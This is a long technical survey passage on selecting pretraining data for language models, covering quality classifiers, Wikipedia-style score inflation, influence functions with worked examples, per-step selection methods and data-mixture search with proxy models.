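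The researchers then divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by the classifier's own scores. As the filter got stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth, and averaging all ten produced the U-shape. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set as well as the crawl. It favours the part of the reference set that looks least like ordinary web text, which is also closer to the benchmark questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, but the same amount of training on the full set did not.

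With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower test accuracy. It did well on ARC-Easy only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

The study's most quoted result is that a model trained on filtered data can outperform one trained on the filter's own reference set. OpenOrca is too small to train a model on without repetition, so the researchers built a larger reference set from the top 20 per cent of the crawl, as ranked by a classifier that used OpenOrca as its reference. A model trained directly on this larger set reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used the set to train a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of that classifier's selection reached 53.8 per cent.

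This result is less surprising than it sounds because the reference set that performed worse was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment compares a strict selection with a mild one. The experiment didn't include a large collection put together by experts, so it doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat one. It does undermine a common justification for these filters, that developers would train on the reference set if there were more of it.

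### A test of the score as a measure of quality

The same study proposes a way to check whether a score tracks quality in some deeper sense. The idea is that learning from good text should help a model even with bad text. Take two datasets, A and B, and train one model on each for the same number of steps. A is better conditioned than B if the model trained on A predicts B at least as well as the model trained on B does:

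L(θ_A, B) ≤ L(θ_B, B),

where θ_A is the model trained on A, and L is its loss on the dataset named after the comma. If training were perfect, A could never win, because nothing prepares a model for B better than B. Real training stops well short of perfection, and noise in the data slows it down. Anyone who had enough of A would then have no reason to train on B.

The researchers first tested this on text they had deliberately damaged. They made a series of datasets in which a growing share of the documents had their tokens in random order. A model trained on a cleaner mix did better on the dirtier mixes than models trained on those dirtier mixes, except when the cleaner mix had no scrambled documents at all, presumably because a model that has never seen scrambled tokens has not learned to handle them.

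They then ran the test on datasets ranked by a quality classifier that used OpenOrca as its reference set, and the ordering disappeared. When they split the pages into separate score bands, the bands of average quality were better conditioned than both the bottom 30 per cent and the top 5 per cent. This means that a model trained on average pages predicted the top pages better than a model trained on the top pages did. They suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

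A model trained only on encyclopaedia articles would be bad at predicting advertisements, however good the articles were, so a poor result on low-scoring pages in this test proves little about the quality of the high-scoring ones. The result for the top 5 per cent is harder to explain this way, because training on lower-scoring text prepared a model better for the highest-scoring pages than training on high-scoring text did. Loss on a set of pages measures a kind of training value, so the test can show that a high score doesn't mark text that is generally good to learn from, but it cannot show whether the text is true or well reasoned.

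The study's practical advice is to use these classifiers to remove bad pages in bulk rather than to pick out a small golden subset.

### Low-scoring pages can still be useful

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ask whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and filtered it in five ways, ranging from a simple English-language filter, which kept 28.2 per cent, to the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, which kept 2.1 per cent. They then trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped, and looked for the lowest loss achievable with each version.

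The unfiltered text was the worst choice for small models or short training runs, but it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The researchers measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, including educational pages, so the test wasn't biased towards junk. They also tried adding random strings of letters, which did little harm to large models. Adding web pages with their words in random order helped, probably because a page that mentions France and Paris together is informative in any order.

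The filters lost here largely because they left too little text. Two per cent of 670 million tokens is about 14 million, and a model that has read the same 14 million tokens many times has little left to learn from them. A developer with trillions of tokens and an ordinary budget does not face this shortage. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens might start to beat a standard filter at around 1e30 operations, over a million times the compute needed to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

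Their result means that a page with a low score may well have training value, though less per token than a page with a high score, and the developer can still use it once the better pages run out. Marin's pipeline uses its five quality bands in much this way. It uses trial models to set how much to draw from each band, and Held considers some documents worth repeating many times.

### Wikipedia style and educational value

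Rubric classifiers avoid some of the oddities of the likelihood ratio because a grader has read the sample pages and applied a stated standard. But the small model that imitates the grades may respond to style rather than substance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by changing the style of pages while preserving their content as far as possible.

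They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu, and had a language model with 72 billion parameters rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's own classifier and two from Nvidia, which were trained on grades from other language models. All three classifiers are based on the same small network, which has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words.

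| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

What matters for selection is how many pages cross the threshold, which is usually 3. The paper is inconsistent here. Its abstract gives a figure of about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. In the body, the figure of just over 7 per cent belongs to NemoCurator Mixtral, with 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu and 5 per cent for NemoCurator Nemotron. With a threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1 per cent of the rewritten pages, which made it the weakest of the three at the top of the scale, although its average score moved least. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers looked at. (The classifier also clearly prefers some subjects to others.)

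Some of the score difference is legitimate. A rewrite that removes clutter and puts the main point first may be better for teaching, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric explicitly rewards clear writing. The paper acknowledges that the rewriting model may also have added or dropped facts. But someone could use the same kind of rewriting to get bad material into a training set, which is the deliberate form of Goodhart's law.

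To find out why the scores were generous, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked the grades that the classifiers learn from. Master's students graded 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students per document. On average, they gave 0.77 points less than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did, so at least part of the generosity seems to come from the language model rather than from the small classifier trained on its grades.

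The 100 documents were not a random sample. The researchers started from the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, the ones most likely to show a problem, and then chose evenly across the language model's grades. Since most web pages get low grades, this gave them far more high-graded documents than a random sample would, and high grades are more likely to be overestimates. The gap for an ordinary page is probably smaller than 0.77.

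### Why a better model can be a worse filter

An experiment with images suggests that replacing an overly generous grader with a more capable one may not help. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) used a range of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can therefore score how well a caption fits, to filter a pool of captioned images from the web. It then trained new models on what each filter kept and tested them on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph.

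A filter's own accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate with the accuracy of the models trained on its selection. One filter was 30 per cent less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP models but selected data about as well. The filter's training data did matter. Mixing in even a small portion of unfiltered pairs made the filter's selections worse at once, while its ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually.

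The difference makes sense because the two tasks have different requirements. To classify a photograph, a model only has to rank the right label above the wrong ones for that picture. A filter has to detect when a caption is unrelated to its picture, and a model trained on many mismatched pairs has learned to treat them as normal.

Later evidence from text is mixed. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, the better summariser chose training data no better than chance, but in Hua and colleagues' pretraining experiment the larger selector did better. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model for more than selection. The model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters and learned from the outputs of three teacher models, extracts the text of a web page and then keeps it, edits out the noise, deletes it or rewrites it. On DCLM's core tests, models trained on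 the results scored 3.8 to 4.7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the best alternative at each size. The alternatives included an expensive system of several cooperating agents. This shows that a small model with the right training can do this work well, but the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the selector's ability.

This suggests that once a model is good enough to understand the material, its general ability is a poor predictor of how well it will filter. The reliable way to compare two filters is to train a separate model on the data each one keeps and compare the results.

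### Replacing the reference set with written instructions

In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a language model a written specification of useful training data. The model reads the raw HTML of a page and either turns it into training text or discards it. Developers usually leave both extracting the text and deciding whether to keep it to rules and classifiers that need little compute. A specification also has an advantage over a reference set because people can read it and argue with it.

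From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. The tokens were also better for training. The study measures this in bits per byte, the average number of bits it would take to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions:

bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × log₂ p(text).

Lower bits per byte means better predictions, and the measure allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. Training on the new data lowered bits per byte by up to 12.9 per cent compared with training on DCLM and Nemotron-CC, across models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters.

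Cleaner extraction, better page selection, and simply having more text could each explain some of the gain, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The models are also small, and the earlier point about scarce data applies, because a filter that keeps 13.5 times as much text has an advantage whenever the alternative is repeating data.

Running a language model over the whole web would be too expensive, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a FastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model (a network that processes text but doesn't generate it) with 68 million. The cascade matched the language model on 94.6 per cent of decisions to keep or discard a page. The significance of that figure depends on how many pages the language model discards. If it discarded nine pages in ten, a program that discarded everything would match it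 90 per cent of the time.

Training on the cascade's data lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 per cent for the two larger models, so the weaker model was again a better filter than the language model it imitated. This may be because the language model's decisions are somewhat erratic, and a small model trained on a great many of them learns their general tendency and not the random variation. Liang then used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it.

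A model that rewrites pages can introduce mistakes into them, a risk that ordinary filtering doesn't have. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the system in *DataOrchestra* around this problem. A model with 1.7 billion parameters decides whether to drop, clean or leave unchanged each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. Cleaning can mean deleting useless lines, repairing broken tables and grammar, or adding explanations. Before training the model on example plans, the researchers carried out each plan and had a much larger model check the result for invented facts and lost information. They retried a failed rewrite up to five times with corrected instructions, and removed that step from the plan if it still failed.

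Models trained on the system's output scored higher on average across 11 tests than models trained on data from any single cleaning method. Two methods that rewrite everything did poorly when models were trained only on the rewritten text. These methods usually raised scores on tests of knowledge but often lowered them on tests of language understanding and common sense. Huang and colleagues suspect that rewriting makes the prose too uniform and breaks up the natural flow of reasoning in the original.

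### Documents above the grader's level

Suppose the crawl contains a new and difficult proof that neither the people who set up the filter nor the models that run it can follow.

A reference-set classifier can recognise that a page is mathematics, is written in complete sentences and isn't an advertisement. If the reference set contains mathematical writing, these features will raise the page's score. But a wrong proof with the same vocabulary and layout as a correct one will have almost the same embedding, and so almost the same score. The likelihood ratio also becomes unreliable for unusual documents, because p_ref and p_raw are both close to zero and the classifier has no similar examples, so it extrapolates from more ordinary pages.

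Under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, the proof would score lower than a school textbook even if the grader understood every line, because the highest grades are for material suited to schoolchildren. That is a reasonable choice for a developer whose tests resemble school exams. But because scores fall as the material gets harder, as they did above a certain level with the judge in the previous section, raising the threshold would remove advanced work first.

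A written specification can ask for advanced material, and a current language model can follow much more of that material than the 2024 model behind FineWeb-Edu's grades. But the models that process the crawl are tiny, and they can pass on only the distinctions they can detect. The cascade's average agreement with the language model can be high even when it misses some of these distinctions. If one page in a thousand is research-level work, the cascade could misjudge all of those pages and its agreement would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

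For such documents, a low threshold is safer than a high one. The score can still separate a finished argument from garbled text or a page of links, and most of the benefit of these filters seems to come from removing that kind of junk. Above that point, a higher score mostly reflects style, subject and difficulty. A high threshold also doesn't keep out text that is fluent but false. Mohri and colleagues say that false content that looks just like good content could do real harm, but they found little of it in Common Crawl. Their copy of the crawl ends before 2023, and until then it still took a person some effort to write a convincing but wrong technical paper.

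## Influence functions and the measured effect of an example

A quality classifier scores a document by how it reads. A developer can also ignore the text and measure the document's effect on a model by training once with the document and once without it, then comparing the two models' losses on a target set. But that takes one training run per document, and Marin started with billions of documents.

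Influence functions estimate the result of that comparison from a single trained model. They come from robust statistics, where Hampel used them in 1974 to study how much one observation can change an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

### The formula

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a training example z. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, R(θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

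R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

At the new minimum, θ_ε, the slope is zero:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope of R changes as each parameter moves. If L is the loss on the target set, the chain rule then gives Koh and Liang's formula:

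dL/dε = −∇L(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The example's gradient gives the direction in which its own loss rises fastest, and training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. Where the average loss curves steeply, a parameter moves only slightly, because a larger move would raise the loss on the other examples. The target's gradient determines whether the movement raises or lowers the target loss. A negative result means the example helps. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of deletion is the result times −1/n.

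The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates.

### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training examples are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ* = 4. The gradient for an example is θ − x, which at θ* is −5 for the example 9, and the Hessian is 1.

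If the target value is 3, the target's gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, and the formula gives −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5. The positive result marks 9 as harmful, so deleting it should lower the target loss by 5/3, from 0.5 to −1.17. But a squared loss can't be negative, and deleting 9 actually moves the estimate to 1.5 and raises the loss to 1.125.

| Target value | Formula's result for 9 | Loss with all three examples | Predicted loss without 9 | Actual loss without 9 |
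|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 (harmful) | 0.5 | −1.17 | 1.125 |
| 8 | −20 (helpful) | 8 | 14.67 | 21.125 |

The formula is right about small changes in weight. If the target is 3, an estimate of 4 is too high, and reducing the weight of the example 9 improves the estimate until the weight is one half, where the estimate equals 3. Reducing the weight further makes the estimate too low. If the target is 8, the same example is helpful, and the formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

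The linear approximation is much better for one document in a corpus of billions than for one number out of three, because the document has so little weight. But selectors usually remove many documents at once, and a filter that discards nine pages in ten makes a change at least as drastic as deleting one of the three numbers.

### Cutting the cost

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Most of the work on influence functions since 2017 has been about avoiding the full Hessian.

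Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. They approximated the curvature layer by layer, using two much smaller tables for each layer, one for its inputs and one for the gradients that reach its outputs. A cruder approach drops the Hessian and simply multiplies the two gradients together. TracIn, a method from 2020, does this at several saved stages (checkpoints) of training and adds up the results:

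score(z) = Σ η_t ⟨∇ℓ(z, θ_t), ∇L(θ_t)⟩,

where η_t is the learning rate at checkpoint t and the angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Here a positive score means that the example helps, and the same goes for the scores in the rest of this section.

The gradients are also very long, with one entry per parameter. TRAK (2023) shortens them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Inner products between the short lists stay close to those between the original gradients.

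DsDm and LESS, both from 2024, turned these tools into selection methods. DsDm uses datamodels, which predict a model's loss on the target from the list of examples it trained on. LESS selects instructions for fine-tuning. It trains the model briefly on a random sample, then computes and compresses the update each candidate would cause under the optimiser in use. It ranks candidates by how closely their updates match the direction of the target examples' updates.

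MATES, also from 2024, uses a small model to estimate the effect of most examples. It trains the main model for one step on each example in a sample and records how the target loss changes. The small model learns to predict those changes from the text, then scores the rest of the pool. MATES repeats this process during training because an example's effect on the main model changes as the model learns.

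Another option is to compute the gradients on a smaller model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* that a compressed model can predict almost as well as the original and still rank data quite differently. When they compressed a small test network by a standard method, its loss held steady for a while, but the agreement between its influence scores and the original's fell much faster. They therefore compress the target model in a way that preserves its gradients, then train the compressed copy to match them.

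In the main test, each proxy selected 5 per cent of Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, and the full-sized model then trained on the selection. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.18 on three benchmarks after training on the selection from a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy, 63.81 with the selection from a ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and 64.69 with its own. A larger proxy, with 3.1 billion parameters, raised the average to 65.32. These differences are small, and the proxies save a moderate amount of time. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring took about 90 minutes with the model itself and 43 to 51 minutes with a proxy, including the time to build the proxy.

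*ZOIF* (2026) estimates influence using only forward passes through the model, without computing gradients. It also skips the preliminary training that would bring the model closer to a minimum, so its score measures gradient similarity and only approximates influence.

Most of these methods now estimate whether one more training step on an example would help, rather than what would happen if the developer deleted it. That is reasonable for choosing what to train on next, but the two estimates can differ. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture, and warns that an estimate of the effect of one of these changes doesn't justify making another.

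### Whether the highest scores go to the right examples

Researchers long judged influence scores on language models by whether the highest-scoring examples seemed relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues set up a stricter test. For a given grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one model on all the training sentences and another without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently taught the first model something about those items. Then they checked how many of the removed sentences were among the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each item.

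Up to 86 per cent of the top ten examples contained the pattern that explains why "there are few cars" is acceptable and "there are all cars" isn't. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", and for facts it was at most 35 per cent in a general corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. A keyword search, which takes almost no computation, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks.

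Many of the apparent misses were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". When the task was recalling a fact that connected two things, 66 per cent of the top sentences from the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of them, and a model probably learns something from how often a name occurs. But 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame a step, similar to one in LESS, that scales all gradients to the same length and so inflates the importance of very short texts.

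These rankings also required someone to know which version of each test item was correct, because they compared each sentence's influence on the correct version with its influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the score for the correct version alone wasn't enough. The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once. Earlier work suggests that influence reflects more abstract similarities in larger models, so these figures may understate what the method can do with them.

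Still, a selector needs to choose data that trains a better model, which doesn't require knowing exactly which sentence taught which fact. Its choices therefore need a different test.

### Selecting at every step of training

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, choose data continuously during pretraining. At each step, the method draws more candidates than it needs and scores each of them by

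U(z) ≈ η ⟨u_z, −∇L⟩ − η² ⟨u_z, Σ u_s⟩,

where u_z is the parameter change that z would cause (apart from the learning rate η) and the sum covers the candidates already selected. The first term rewards updates that lower the target loss. The second penalises updates that repeat what the selected examples already do. OPUS then draws examples at random with probability proportional to exp(U/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random, so lower-scoring examples still have a chance.

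Many earlier methods used the raw gradient for u_z. Modern optimisers reshape gradients before applying them, and OPUS accounts for this. Its target is text from the training corpus that resembles the benchmarks. Across ten benchmarks, its accuracy was on average 2.2 per cent higher than that of random selection, with 4.7 per cent more computation. Training on 30 billion selected tokens gave better results than training on 200 billion unselected ones.

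Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, tested the same approach with five optimisers on models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, keeping half of the candidates at each step. It usually helped for the same number of training tokens. With AdamW, the most common optimiser, it lowered the larger model's loss on the target tasks from 2.995 to 2.891. It did not help the larger model with Lion, which keeps only the sign of each entry in its update. Lion combines each new gradient with a running average of past ones before taking the sign, and the average usually determines the sign, so the candidates all look much the same.

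For the same number of tokens read, however, ordinary training gave better results than selection with all five optimisers. A selector that keeps half of the candidates processes twice as many tokens as the model trains on, and in these experiments training on all of them would have worked better. The gap was smaller for the larger model, so selection may outperform ordinary training at a larger scale. These results are hard to reconcile with OPUS's figure of 4.7 per cent. OPUS uses several shortcuts to reduce the compute needed for scoring, and whether selection is worthwhile depends largely on how well those shortcuts work.

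Fan and colleagues also worked out how many candidates to draw. By the normal-curve arithmetic used earlier for imperfect judges, keeping the top fraction α raises the average score by the curve's height at the cut-off, divided by α. But each token kept requires reading 1/α tokens, so the gain per token read equals the curve's height at the cut-off. The curve is highest in the middle, so keeping half gives the largest gain per token read. Their trials with the smaller model matched this prediction.

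### The score depends on the model and the target

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured influence directly. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of computer code. Then, for each of 20,000 new code samples in ten programming languages, they gave the model a single training step and recorded how much its loss fell on target sets for seven programming tasks. The tasks came from five benchmarks, including HumanEval, which supplied one task each in Python, Java and C++.

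Over five repetitions, further training on the better-scoring half of the samples generally gave better results than training on the worse-scoring half. This shows that the scores contain information, but beating the worse half is an easier test than beating a random half, which would presumably have fallen in between.

The scores changed a great deal during training. Scores from a checkpoint at 20 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.56 with those at 40 billion and only 0.26 with those at 100 billion. They changed less later, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion. If a developer scores a corpus only once, early in training, the ranking therefore soon goes out of date.

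The scores also changed with the target. A sample that helped with HumanEval problems in one language tended to help with the same problems in another. But scores for DS-1000, a set of Python data-science tasks, correlated negatively with scores for all three HumanEval versions, down to −0.38. Python samples were no more useful on average than others for the Python tasks, but their scores varied more, so the best and worst samples for a task were often in the task's own language.

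GPT-4o's grades for educational value did not predict these scores. Average influence fell slightly as the grade rose from 1 to 4. The grades may be poor, or one training step may be a poor measure of how much a clear, well-explained program helps a model over a whole run. Further training on the samples GPT-4o graded highest would help to decide between these explanations.

A small model that read the code couldn't predict the scores either. The researchers copied the MATES procedure, with 20,000 fresh measurements for every 20 billion tokens of training, but the correlation between predicted and measured scores never rose above about 0.16. Data chosen this way was not significantly better than random data. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a similar predictor did worse than a ready-made small model that computed real gradients (45.70 against 47.35 for the Llama model). Influence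 seems to depend on things about the model that aren't visible in the text, which makes it an interesting source of information but hard to approximate with little compute.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tried to do without a target set. They take the final parameters of a finished training run as the destination, and credit each update with the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to them:

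contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖².

Across 18 configurations of Pythia, a family of openly documented models, literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. This gives some support to many developers' practice of moving mathematics and code towards the end of training.

The rankings still depend on which checkpoint is chosen as the destination. Using one close to the end hardly changed them, but using much earlier ones changed them markedly. A run on terrible data also has final parameters, and by this measure that data would have contributed a lot to reaching them. The method describes how a run unfolded, so a developer would need other evidence that the run was worth imitating before using the method to select data.

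### Effects that do not add up

A selector that ranks examples one by one assumes that the value of a set is the sum of the values of its members. The three-number example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. With a target of 3, deleting the 9 raises the loss by 0.625, and deleting the 1 instead raises it by 2.625. Deleting both leaves only the 2, and the loss is 0.5, the same as before any deletion.

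Repetition causes the opposite problem. If two documents explain the same thing equally well, deleting either one does little harm because the other remains, but deleting both may do a lot. When selectors add data, they might give high scores to a thousand near-identical explanations although the model needs only a few. OPUS's penalty for repeated updates deals with this within a single step. It can't detect an example that repeats something from a different batch, except to the extent that the model has already learned it and the gradient has shrunk.

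It also matters whether a selector scores documents or tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which deleting the 10 per cent of documents that most influenced a small model's toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent, while penalising particular tokens reduced it by a factor of four to ten.

Xing and colleagues warn that relying heavily on influence could make the training data less diverse, but they didn't measure this. Chen and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance from each selected example to its nearest neighbour. For a multilingual question-answering task, this distance was 13.1 in the ready-made model's selection and 15.3 to 16.2 in the selections made by the three influence-preserving proxies. Models trained on the proxies' selections performed better, but those selections also matched the target more closely, so it isn't clear how much of the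 improvement came from diversity.

### Sensitivity to wording

Gradients reflect everything about a text, including its layout and phrasing. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of a set of target examples, with the same content but slightly different wording or format. They then used each version to select 5 per cent of a pool of instructions.

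They measured overlap as the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For LESS, this averaged 48 per cent with one model and 40 per cent with another, so two selections typically shared about 65 and 57 per cent of their examples. In the worst case, a set of school mathematics problems, the overlap was 13 per cent, so rephrasing the questions without changing the mathematics replaced more than three quarters of the selected data.

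To remedy this, they use gradients from a single middle layer of the network, where the signal is strong and changes little with wording, and combine the resulting ranking with one based on the meaning of the text. Average overlap rose to 58 and 49 per cent, which still leaves a lot of instability.

Unstable selections can still be good, because a large pool may contain many equally good subsets and rewording the target may just switch between them. Gu and colleagues' method beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points with one model and 1.0 with the other. With the second model, random selection beat training on the whole pool by 1.1 points. But a developer can't infer much from the selection of a particular example if a slightly different instruction would have excluded it.

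### Finding value in text that nobody understands

In principle, influence can measure the training value of examples that no reader or quality classifier can judge. Nobody can yet say which parts of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 contain its important ideas. But if training on one part lowers a model's loss on other problems in number theory, that part has training value, whether or not anyone can explain why. The target set, here those other problems, then determines what counts as valuable, because the selector cannot judge the proof itself.

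That means its answers have to be right for reasons that don't depend on the selector, and they have to reach the level at which the new material might help. Xing and colleagues' HumanEval targets show how easily a target can fall short of this. They had another model, CodeLlama-34B, write the reference solutions, and left out the problems that were too complex. That was sensible for testing a small model, but a sample that taught a better method than CodeLlama's would get credit only if it happened to make CodeLlama's code easier to predict.

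A target can avoid this by checking results rather than comparing wording. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. The method estimates a practice problem's influence by comparing the update it would cause with the update the target problems would cause. Any line of reasoning counts if the final answer is correct. The method saves time by reusing attempts collected before training, and chooses a new tenth of the data at each stage.

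With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reached a given level of performance in 2.66 times fewer training steps than training on all the data. After 500 steps, it averaged 69.5 per cent on the two benchmarks it was targeting, about what training on all the data achieved after 1,000. The step count excludes the compute used for scoring, but the result is encouraging because the target needs only final answers, which are much easier to verify than explanations.

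The same method cannot measure how useful a problem is if the model fails every attempt at it. The method credits each attempt with the difference between its reward and the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero, so the gradient is zero and the problem has no measured influence, however much the model might learn from a solution. Similarly, if the model fails every attempt at the target problems, nothing in the pool can get a useful score. Matlin and colleagues note more generally that near-chance performance on a target limits what attribution can find, and that some data becomes useful only after a model has learned the prerequisites. So a low score for a difficult text may just mean that the model has not learned them yet, and the developer should score the text again later.

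A high score needs checking too, since a passage of number theory could help a model by teaching it notation rather than any new idea. A developer could test this by scoring the passage alongside a copy that has the same vocabulary and layout but gets the key steps wrong. If the scores are similar, the idea probably isn't what helped. For a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm that the altered copy is invalid, so nobody has to follow the argument to run the test.

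Matlin and colleagues want to go beyond ranking documents, since a ranking is useful only for the run that produced it. They propose using influence to discover which properties make text valuable, then selecting new data by those properties. They report no experiments, but they say the proposal fails if criteria found this way can't beat cheap filters on new text for the same total cost, including the cost of discovering the criteria. The proposal also relies on people being able to describe what the high-scoring documents have in common. With text that nobody understands, people may only be able to describe its style and subject.

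## Searching for the best data mixture with small trial models

Influence methods score examples one at a time, but the effects of several examples don't simply add up. A mixture search avoids this problem by testing whole training sets. The developer divides the data into groups, trains many small models, called proxy models, on different proportions of these groups, and uses the results to choose the proportions for the large model.

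### From trial mixtures to a final one

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe three steps that many current methods share.

1. Sample a range of mixtures, train a proxy model on each, and test it.
2. Fit a function that predicts the test results from the proportions.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted result, and train the large model on it.

The groups can be topics or sources, such as Wikipedia or a code archive. *CLIMB*, a method from Nvidia, forms groups by automatically clustering documents with similar meanings, then repeats the search over several rounds.

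In this example with invented numbers, a developer has two groups of data, prose and code, and trains four proxy models. The developer tests each model on prose and code, and wants the lowest average loss.

| Share of code | Loss on prose test | Loss on code test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.861 | 0.768 | 0.815 |
| 30% | 0.891 | 0.620 | 0.756 |
| 70% | 1.003 | 0.524 | 0.764 |
| 90% | 1.102 | 0.511 | 0.807 |

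If w is the share of code, these curves fit the results:

prose loss = 0.80 + 0.05 exp(2w)

code loss = 0.50 + 0.40 exp(−4w).

The average is lowest where the two slopes cancel, when 0.1 exp(2w) = 1.6 exp(−4w). That gives exp(6w) = 16, so w = 0.46. The predicted average there is 0.744, lower than in any of the four trials, so the search selects an untested mixture.

The best mixture depends on the tests as well as the data. If the prose test counts three times as much as the code test, the best share of code drops to 28 per cent. The mixture also depends on how much data is available. Suppose the large model needs 1,000 billion tokens and only 100 billion tokens of code exist. A 46 per cent share would require 4.6 passes through the code. With a limit of four passes, the share can't exceed 40 per cent, and the predicted average rises very slightly, to 0.746.

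Chen and colleagues found that limits on repetition can change a mixture greatly. They divided a collection of web text into 24 topics. As they gradually relaxed the limit, the share of software development rose and the share of literature fell. Much of the literature had apparently been included because the more useful topics had run out.

### Excess loss and regression

An older method, DoReMi, needs only two small models and no benchmarks. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a reference model on ordinary proportions. They then train a proxy model of the same size and track its excess loss on each group, which is how much worse it predicts the group's text than the finished reference model does. At every step, each group's weight α changes according to

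new α ∝ α × exp(η × excess loss),

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With η = 1, two groups that start at 50 per cent each and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 move to 55 and 45 per cent. The final mixture is the average of the weights over the whole run.

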